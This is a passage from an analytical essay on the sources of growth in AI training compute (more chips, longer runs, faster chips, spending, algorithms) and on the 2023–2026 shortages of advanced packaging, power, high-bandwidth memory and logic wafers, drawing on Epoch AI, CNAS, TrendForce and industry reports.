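Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, while Barnett expects compute caps to slow it only a little. Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between discovering a method and benefiting from it. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in about 28 hours. A strict cap would not have prevented the Transformer's invention, but it would have limited how far the Transformer's advantage could grow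 with scale.

Barnett also counts every innovation equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain, so losing half of the 36 innovations could remove much more or much less than half of the benefit.

The results do differ for methods whose value appears only at large scale. Kaplan's team drew the wrong conclusion about how to balance parameters and training text, partly because its models were small. The Chinchilla experiments that corrected it used 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s about a year. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to avoidable choices in the original set-up, so an experiment using less compute might have caught it. But a small laboratory cannot know in advance which of its disappointing ideas would have worked with more compute.

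Discovery is also getting more expensive. Barnett found that innovations that used significant compute needed 2.5 times as much each year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and he accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress. But 10²⁴ FLOP is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025, so a laboratory could get that much compute by buying more of the chips that factories already make.

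## Where the growth in computing power since 2012 came from

AlexNet's training run in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a billionfold increase in just under thirteen years, or about fivefold a year. Nvidia's H100 is only about 600 times as fast as one of AlexNet's two graphics cards. The remaining factor of more than a million came mainly from using more chips and running them longer.

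Training compute has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year, though the rate has varied. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out, the rate was 5.3-fold, but it slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up by using more of it. Above about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of fivefold a year for leading language models.

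### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Training compute can grow through more chips, faster chips, longer runs or better use of each chip's speed. Epoch AI took the ten largest models at each point since 2018 and estimated a constant yearly growth factor for each of these four quantities by fitting a straight line to its logarithm over time. It repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the data to see how much the results depended on particular models. The ranges below contain the middle 80% of the results.

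| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Range | Share of growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | About 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | About 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | About 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6, a little less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. Developers often disclose one figure and not another, so each growth rate comes from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3-fold a year. The share of top speed used has also risen, by perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but that estimate covers only 22 models.

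The split changes somewhat with the start date and the models included. Starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year, and looking only at the top five models raises the share due to more chips to 48%. Faster chips contributed to the growth in every version but were never its main source.

### Freezing chip speed

These rates allow a rough version of the freeze test for chip speed. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, by about threefold a year on the estimate that Epoch AI uses, so effective compute grows by

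1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 × 3 ≈ 10.9 times a year

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, 0.52 + 0.43 + 0.34 + 1.10 = 2.39. Chip speed contributes 0.34 of the 2.39, or 14%.

| What stops improving | Yearly growth in effective compute | Reduction in growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 times | None |
| Chip speed | 7.8 times | 14% |
| Length of runs | 7.1 times | 18% |
| Number of chips | 6.5 times | 22% |
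| Algorithms | 3.6 times | 46% |

If chip speed stopped improving, a developer who had been gaining a factor of ten every 11.6 months would need 13.5 months. Epoch AI estimates the algorithmic gain at two to six times a year, so the slowdown would be 17% at the low end of that range and 11% at the high end.

This is too simple in several ways, most of which understate the importance of chips. One problem is that training runs cannot keep getting longer. A developer who wants a model finished by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T delivers effective compute in proportion to T × e⁻ᵍᵀ, which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar of hardware buys grows 1.35-fold a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year.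 So g is ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Runs should reach that length around May 2027, though it could happen anytime from 2025 to 2029. After that, growth in training compute will fall by a third from its past rate unless developers buy chips faster. If chip speeds then stopped improving, growth in effective compute would fall by 17% instead of 14%. Longer runs would offset a little of that loss, because developers would have less reason to wait for new chips and the best length would rise to about 11 months.

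The calculation also assumes that developers would keep adding 69% more chips every year at any price, but their budgets are limited. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year. If budgets had grown at that rate and computing had not become cheaper, training compute would have grown 2.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would have grown 7.2-fold a year instead of 12.5-fold, which is a 22% lower growth rate on a log scale.

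Algorithmic gains may also depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the gain they reconstructed to changes that work better at larger scale. On a pessimistic reading, 88% of algorithmic progress would slow by the same proportion as growth in training compute. Frozen chip speed would then cut the growth of effective compute by 25%, and frozen prices by 37%.

The plausible answers range from about a seventh to somewhat more than a third. A long freeze might also discourage investors, an effect that calculations like these can't capture. But even in the worst of these cases, effective compute would still grow almost fivefold a year, so it is hard to argue that a lack of better chips is holding AI back.

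### How much of a faster chip is better materials

Faster chips are not all the work of materials scientists. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, showed where the company's gains came from in a 2023 lecture. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the K20X of 2012, which did about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which does up to 4,000 trillion. He split the thousandfold gain into four factors:

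| Source of the gain | Factor | Share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | About 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | About 12.5 | 37% |
| Process technology, from "28 nm" to "5 nm" | About 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity, or skipping zeros | About 2 | 10% |

The instructions matter because a processor uses energy to fetch them as well as to do the arithmetic. In Dally's example, fetching an instruction and its data takes 30 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition take 1.5. An instruction to multiply whole blocks of numbers has the same overhead, but its arithmetic takes 110 picojoules. The overhead therefore falls from twenty times the energy used for arithmetic to about a quarter of it, with no change in the transistors.

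The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the design gains differently, attributing a factor of 4 to number formats and a factor of 100 to the rest of the architecture. It gives the same factor of 2.5 for process technology and clock speed. A summary of a more recent lecture by Dally, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), reports a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, again mostly from sources other than process technology.

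If process technology accounts for 13% of the gain in chip speed, and chip speed accounts for 14% of the growth in effective compute, then process technology directly accounts for only about 2% of that growth. This estimate is rough, since Dally and Epoch AI measure speed differently, and it is probably too low. Dally's split credits design with the whole gain from complex instructions, but smaller transistors made room for the circuits that carry them out. Dally also has a possible conflict of interest, since he works for a company that designs chips and pays others to make them. By Nvidia's specifications, the K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Crediting process technology with this entire elevenfold increase would raise its share of the growth in effective compute to about 5%.

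The thousandfold figure is a flawed comparison because it sets 32-bit arithmetic on the old chip against 8-bit arithmetic on the new one, and because half of the new chip's speed is available only when the model's numbers contain enough zeros in the right places. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of comparison in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, left out formats below 16 bits, and found that speed grew 62% a year. They used 32-bit speeds for older chips that had no 16-bit circuits, so their method still includes one change of format.

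| How speed is measured | Growth per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dally: smallest number format available, zeros skipped | About 100% | 1,000-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: 16-bit, including tensor cores | 62% | 127-fold |
| Epoch AI: chips used for the largest training runs | 41% | 31-fold |
| Rahman: 16-bit, before the extra gain from tensor cores | 36% | 22-fold |

The last row comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI. He credits growing transistor counts and better manufacturing as well as specialised design. Both accounts are fair, but process technology looks much more important in Rahman's because his comparison excludes the tricks that Dally's includes.

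Past shares may also be a poor guide to the next decade. Del Sozzo and colleagues, like Dettmers, doubt that gains from shorter number formats can continue. If they run out, a larger part of any further improvement will have to come from manufacturing. Dally thinks designers still have room to improve chips. His group built a small test chip on a 5 nm process that did 96 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, compared with 9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for the H100. The test chip performed far fewer functions than a full processor and ran at a very low voltage, so a product would not match it. Still, the test shows that designers can make large gains in efficiency without a new manufacturing process.

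Dally concluded that hardware limits progress in deep learning. He evidently did not mean that materials limit it, since they account for a minor part of the growth in his own figures.

### What a dollar buys

Buyers paid more for the faster chips. In the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, the speed of each year's best Nvidia GPU rose 69% a year, its price 23% and its power consumption nearly 9%. The 2007 model drew 171 watts and the 2025 model draws 1,100. Speed per watt improved by 55% a year and speed per dollar by a little under 40%. Across the whole range of data-centre GPUs, speed per dollar rose slightly faster, at 41% a year, because the top models are the most expensive. Memory bandwidth per dollar rose only about 8% a year across that range, another sign of the memory wall.

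Older data show slower progress. Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, growing about 32% a year. Those figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, and the sample includes many gaming cards.

The latest estimate covers chips that companies bought for AI. Epoch AI divided the computing power sold in each quarter by the money spent on it, adjusted for inflation. It weighted each operation by its number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 36 to 66%. It hardly grew until mid-2024, when most buyers were still getting H100s, and someone measuring the trend then might have concluded that it had ended. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the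 H100s.

Much of a chip's price has little to do with the difficulty of making it. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI's comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners but what Nvidia charges its customers, which includes a large profit. A fall in Nvidia's profit margin could therefore make computing considerably cheaper for its customers without any advance in materials.

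### How much was money

Spending has been the largest source of growth at every level for which figures exist. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. Each year, hardware costs rose 1.9-fold and power needs doubled. Few systems had more than 10,000 chips in 2019, but xAI's Colossus later had 200,000. GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could train it in under two hours.

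Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales show the same pattern for the whole industry. In 2025 dollars, its quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending rose 16-fold and computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold each quarter rose about 40-fold.

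| What grew | Growth in computing power | Growth in spending | Share due to spending, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 4.2-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year | 61% |
| Leading clusters | 2.5-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year | 70% |
| AI chips sold per quarter, 2023–2025 | 40-fold in total | 16-fold in total | 75% |

OpenAI's growth in computing power also came mostly from building more data centre capacity. According to Epoch AI, the company tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 a year from getting more computing out of each watt.

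The table divides the growth between spending and hardware, but the percentages don't fully show what caused it, because spending depends partly on hardware. Companies spend more on computing partly because it has become cheaper and the models have improved, so budgets might have grown more slowly without faster chips.

By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). At 40% of top speed, they could do about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, nearly 400 times as many as Grok 4's training run. Training runs have grown about twice as fast each year as the computing power of new chips. This could continue for another eight or nine years before a single run needed every AI chip in the world for a year, though most of the chips will be in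 use for other things long before then.

The supply of new computing power is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold that year, when buyers rushed to get H100s after ChatGPT appeared, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The record for the largest AI data centre has grown faster than the total, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count. Parts and power were also in short supply during this period.

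### A warning from 2022

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that AI would soon be unable to rely on ever more computing power. It started from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet, or grown more than 11-fold a year.

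Lohn and Musser gave three reasons why the trend would break. The first was cost. By June 2026, a single training run on the trend line would cost more than the US economy produces in a year, assuming Google's rental prices and no improvement in computing power per dollar. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027, because the trend grows too fast for almost any plausible fall in prices to offset.

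The second reason was chip supply. They estimated that about 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year, and calculated that by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI processor in the world for three years. As they suspected, their estimate of the number of processors was far too high, because it assumed Nvidia had the same share of data-centre sales in units as in revenue. But even a tenfold error would have moved the date by only a year. The third reason was the traffic between processors. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further than they already had, when one of the largest systems used 4,480 GPUs.

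The 3.4-month doubling in training compute did not last. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. Extending the trend to July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, gives about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 900 times as much as Grok 4 used.

Lohn and Musser concluded that progress would have to shift away from "the dominant strategy of the past decade—more compute" towards better algorithms and more specialised applications. Instead, training compute grew about 1,700-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or more than fourfold a year. Growth slowed rather than stopped, as they had said it probably would, so their main mistake was underestimating how much growth remained. They also advised governments to prioritise talent over outspending rivals on computing, but companies went on to increase their yearly spending on AI chips fivefold between 2023 and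 2025.

One of their estimates was close. To illustrate how demanding future models would be, they guessed that GPT-4, which did not yet exist, would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so this comes to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 came out just over a year later, and Epoch AI later estimated that it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half their guess.

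Lohn and Musser's view of hardware explains part of the error. They wrote that Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017. That was true of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but developers were training models with 16-bit tensor cores, where the A100 was 2.5 times as fast and cost only 19% more to rent. Lohn and Musser knew about the gain from lower precision and expected it to run out soon, but it lasted for at least two more generations of chips.

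They also considered whether quantum computers or neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, could sustain the trend, and correctly judged that neither would arrive in time. The 1,700-fold increase came from silicon processors, which companies bought in much larger numbers and ran for longer.

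## Shortages of chips, memory and power, 2023 to 2026

Training compute has grown mainly because companies bought more chips, and since 2023 they have usually wanted more than manufacturers could supply. The scarcest input has changed from year to year. The dates in the table overlap because companies with different contracts ran short of different inputs.

| What was scarce | When | What relieves it |
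|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 2023, and late 2024 to early 2025 | More packaging lines |
| Power for data centres | 2024 and 2025 | Power plants, electrical equipment and grid connections |
| High-bandwidth memory, then ordinary memory | 2025 onwards | New memory factories and denser memory chips |
| Wafers for the most advanced processors | 2026 | New processor factories |

All four are capacity constraints, since companies already know how to build more of what is scarce. Memory is a partial exception because it has become difficult to make memory chips denser, which is how manufacturers used to get much more out of each factory.

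### What money could and could not buy

An AI chip has three expensive components. The logic die does the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it with data, and advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to its customers' designs, produces most of the world's advanced logic dies and packages nearly all AI chips. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities.

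Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS, TSMC's form of advanced packaging, in 2025. They also used over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut logic dies, by its estimate.

Buyers with 12% of the supply of a component can get more by outbidding phone makers, but buyers who already have 90% would increase their supply by only a ninth if they bought everything that is left. Packaging and memory therefore held back the production of AI chips in 2025 more than logic did.

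The estimates are indirect because Epoch AI infers the number of chips from company revenues and assumed prices, then calculates the components from each chip's design. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives slightly lower figures, about 11% for logic and 80 to 85% for packaging after TSMC had expanded. The gap between logic and the other two components is much larger than the differences between the estimates.

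Packaging ran short first. In TSMC's CoWoS packaging, the logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC built more lines, and by the estimates Epoch AI uses, capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

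TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) reports a forecast by TrendForce, a market research company, that TSMC's capacity for advanced chip packaging would reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year. TSMC had sold this kind of packaging since the early 2010s, so it could relieve the shortage by adding more of the same capacity.

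### Altman's energy breakthrough

Power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. At Davos in January 2024, Sam Altman said future AI would need far more energy than people expected, and that there was "no way to get there without a breakthrough". Reuters reported that he saw nuclear fusion, or cheaper solar power and storage, as the way forward. He had invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion.

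Data centres have since grown without fusion. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that they got about 30% of their electricity from coal, 27% from renewables, 26% from natural gas and 15% from nuclear power. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers to start its first large cluster quickly. Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed in 2019. Helion has promised to start supplying Microsoft with fusion power in 2028.

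Altman was talking about the future, so he could still be right about training runs large enough to need a big share of the world's electricity. But the companies that ran short of power in 2024 and 2025 already knew how to generate electricity. They lacked turbines, transformers and grid connections.

Generating power on site does not avoid the equipment shortage. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that off-grid plants need many of the same parts as grid-connected ones. In its scenarios, which are illustrations rather than forecasts, disrupted supplies of key parts for grid-connected systems would reduce the capacity available in 2030 by 7 to 31%.

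Some delays that look like power shortages also have financial causes. OpenAI's main Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was supposed to have its full 1.2 gigawatts by March 2026. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that this may not happen until mid-2027. OpenAI and Oracle also abandoned a planned expansion of nearly a gigawatt, a decision Palladium attributes largely to a change in OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts.

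Altman had earlier put energy first, but in February 2026 he said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and "right now, again, it's chips." CNAS points out that the shortages affect one another. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers see less demand and build less capacity, which leaves too few chips when the power arrives.

### How manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory

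DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. A factory makes hundreds of DRAM chips on one wafer by adding and removing thin layers in hundreds of steps. For ordinary memory, the manufacturer then cuts the wafer into chips and packages them.

HBM takes several more steps to make. The manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each chip, fills them with copper, and grinds the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair. It then stacks eight or twelve chips on a base chip, and data travels up and down the stack through the copper. The stack delivers data so quickly because the base chip has 1,024 data connections to the processor, or 2,048 in the latest version, HBM4.

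CNAS reports that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM. The holes and extra wiring that connect HBM's stacked chips leave less room on each chip for memory cells. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one faulty layer can ruin the stack. If each of twelve layers has a 98% chance of working, only about 78% of stacks work (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78).

The two effects multiply. As an illustration, if a gigabyte of HBM took twice the area of ordinary memory and a third of the output failed, each working gigabyte would need 2 ÷ ⅔ = 3 times as much wafer area.

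Manufacturers therefore make less memory in total when they make more HBM. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that HBM will take nearly 30% of the three main suppliers' DRAM wafers in 2027, up from 23% in 2026. The table shows the effect if the number of wafers stays the same and HBM takes three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. One unit is the amount of ordinary memory made from one wafer.

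| | 23% of wafers for HBM | 30% of wafers for HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory from 100 wafers | 77 | 70 |
| HBM from 100 wafers | 7.7 | 10 |
| Total | 84.7 | 80 |

Output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rises by 30%, but total memory output falls by more than 5%, leaving less for buyers of phones and laptops. Suppliers must add wafers just to keep total output constant.

AI chips also use more memory with each generation. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the four designers' component spending, according to Epoch AI. That spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

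### The technical part of the memory shortage

Denser chips would have made the shortage much milder. The capacity of a DRAM chip, which once grew by 26 to 59% a year, now grows by less than 15%. If chips stay about the same size, a factory's memory output can grow at the same rate without processing more wafers.

SK hynix's managers also said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that more factories would not increase supply proportionally, because finer manufacturing adds fewer bits than it once did and advanced products use more resources. They expected the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Denser chips alone could have provided that much growth at the old rates of improvement in density.

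Of the recent shortages, the DRAM shortage is the best evidence for the claim that materials breakthroughs are the main bottleneck. A new material or cell design that made DRAM denser would relieve the shortage, which is now raising the cost of AI. But more ordinary factories would also relieve it, so it is still a capacity constraint, and a breakthrough would mostly save money and time.

SK hynix's managers confirmed that some customers were ordering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 so that they could build more AI chips from a limited supply of memory. The same number of DRAM chips makes 1.5 times as many 8-layer stacks as 12-layer ones. Each stack holds less, but newer DRAM chips with more capacity make up for much of the loss.

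### Why a new factory takes years

Until 2026, AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding other customers. But production of AI computing power was more than tripling every year, and AI chips were moving to TSMC's "3 nm" lines, where they competed for capacity with chips for the latest phones. CNAS reports that these lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from late 2025, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand was about three times what the company could produce.

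Offering more money did not always secure supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that some customers offered twice the usual price for scarce components. But TSMC kept some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand for AI disappeared. Customers have booked its "2 nm" capacity through 2028, as well as a fourth factory in Arizona where construction had not begun.

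A new factory for advanced logic chips takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Its clean rooms must be cleaner than an operating theatre, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The owner then has to install lithography machines and other specialised equipment and adjust hundreds of manufacturing steps until most of the chips work. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the lithography machines. Their money could start construction sooner, but building the lines and adjusting the steps would still take years.

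Manufacturers also chose not to build earlier. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. Memory makers were losing money at the time, and earlier booms had ended badly for them. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three, partly because of bankruptcies that followed overbuilding.

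An example helps explain manufacturers' caution. Suppose they expect demand for a component to double every year, and a factory takes three years to build. To meet demand when the factory opens, they must build capacity for eight times the present level. If demand grows by only 50% a year, it will reach 3.4 times the present level, and more than half of the capacity will stand idle.

In *The Endless Chip War*, published in War on the Rocks, the chip researcher Rakesh Kumar lists shortages in 1994–1995, 1998, 2000, 2011 and 2020–2023. He attributes them to cautious investment, bad forecasts, natural disasters and trade disputes, and all of them ended without a new kind of chip.

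### The memory market in November 2026

The shortage spread from HBM to all DRAM as manufacturers moved wafers to HBM. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). OpenAI alone reportedly reserved up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025, about 40% of world output (CSIS, *AI Has a Memory Problem*).

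SK hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity through long-term contracts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company describes its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting sales still under negotiation. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) says one of the company's new plants, costing $13 billion, won't open until 2030.

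In its third-quarter results, SK hynix (2026) blamed the shortage on difficult manufacturing and the time needed to build factories. Other companies expect the shortage to end sooner. Herbst reports the forecast of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and sells finished modules. Digitec's *Trendforce* (2026) compares Micron's view with TrendForce's late-November forecast.

| Forecaster | Expectation |
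|---|---|
| SK hynix | Demand exceeds supply through 2030 |
| Micron | Fiscal 2027 and 2028 are clearly tighter than 2026, with no end date |
| Team Group | The worst lasts until mid-2027, and supply matches demand in late 2028 at the earliest |
| TrendForce, main forecast | DRAM prices level off in late 2027 and fall from early 2028 |
| TrendForce, low-demand forecast | DRAM prices fall from late 2027 |

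Some of these forecasts are compatible. TrendForce predicts the price of ordinary DRAM, while the manufacturers mean all memory, including HBM. But Micron expects a tighter market in 2028, which conflicts with the forecast of falling prices that year. TrendForce had newer information about demand, including doubts about data-centre construction after the American midterm elections and stricter export rules.

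Predicting a long shortage also helps memory makers in price negotiations. The head of the computer maker Acer has accused them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their profits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026). *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, as investors feared that AI spending would slow.

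SK hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026 and to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders, much of it from the sale of an investment. It had the money to invest more, and it expects to sell everything it can make until 2030. It may be unable to build faster, or it may still fear a glut.

High prices can limit computing even for buyers who get all the memory they order. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) forecast that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If spending in 2025 was 100, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from 105 to 95. TrendForce has become less certain about memory prices in 2028, so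 the squeeze might be short.

### Where materials fit in

TSMC's 3 nm lines were running above their planned capacity, so they were not short of helium, gallium or any other material used in the factory. This suggests that materials were not the main limit on AI chips. It is weaker evidence about the supply of the special glass cloth and insulating film in the base beneath the finished chip, because manufacturers add these later. A few Japanese companies dominate the supply of both.

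CNAS and Epoch AI both list wafers, memory and packaging among the main limits on AI chip production, and neither list includes any material. A fire or an export ban could still make a material the scarcest input for a time. Buyers would then need another factory or supplier for a known product, which is a different problem from the missing materials that Beckmann and Krause describe.

### Epoch AI's forecasts compared with events

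In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030. Its central estimates were 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for power, 9 × 10²⁹ for chip production, 2 × 10³⁰ for data and 3 × 10³¹ for delays between processors. It concluded that developers could probably reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if they were willing to pay.

Power and chips were the two lowest limits in the study, and both have since run short. The study projected that production of AI processors would grow by 30 to 100% a year, limited by packaging and HBM. TSMC's packaging capacity grew by almost 90% in 2025, near the top of that range despite the shortage, and forecasts for 2026 imply similar growth.

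Training runs were also on course in 2025. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if compute grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. Epoch AI knows of no larger run since Grok 4, but developers now publish so little that this could reflect secrecy instead of a slowdown.

The study also projected that a single site could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Abilene would reach the lower end of that range in 2027 even with its delay. The cancelled expansion shows that developers might decide not to build everything that is technically possible.

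In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because larger projects take longer, so investors have to commit more money further ahead, knowing less about whether the previous investment paid off. Memory contracts of up to five years and orders for a factory that does not exist yet fit this account. The evidence for the slowdown itself is less clear. Growth in the computing power of new AI chips slowed after 2023 but then held steady, and the largest data centres kept growing quickly.

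### Did AI progress slow down?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Before April 2024, the best score rose about half as fast. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year. The best models therefore improved faster during the packaging and power shortages than before them, and their improvement had not slowed by September 2026.

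The shortages may have mattered even though supply grew very fast, because demand grew faster. The leading developers also got more than an equal share of the supply by outbidding phone makers, smaller AI companies and university researchers, none of whom affect the best score on the index. IDC, a market research company, expects smartphone shipments to fall by nearly 17% in 2026, according to Herbst.

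Developers can also protect research by limiting what they offer customers. CNAS reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times in March 2026. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI was holding back features and models because it lacked computing power. Research was not fully protected either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's most intense internal discussions were about which teams got the chips.

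Rental prices are better evidence of demand than statements from executives who sell chips or need to raise money, since those executives have reasons to say demand is enormous. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, but an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. The rental price of the B200 rose by about 15% between January and March. Customers were evidently willing to pay for more computing than they could get.

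Shortages also take time to affect models. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Adding a training run of 8.6 months, the optimal length according to Epoch AI's earlier figures, brings the total to just over a year, not counting installation and testing. A shortage of TSMC wafers in early 2026 would therefore affect models released in 2027.

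CNAS calls chip production "a binding constraint" on how fast companies can add computing power, and the prices and booked factories support this. It also calls chips a significant bottleneck on AI progress itself, which is harder to establish. CNAS wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and its case for them is stronger if chips are scarce. The index can't show whether AI would have improved faster with more chips (the plenty test), because no leading developer had as many chips as it wanted.

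## Export controls as a natural experiment

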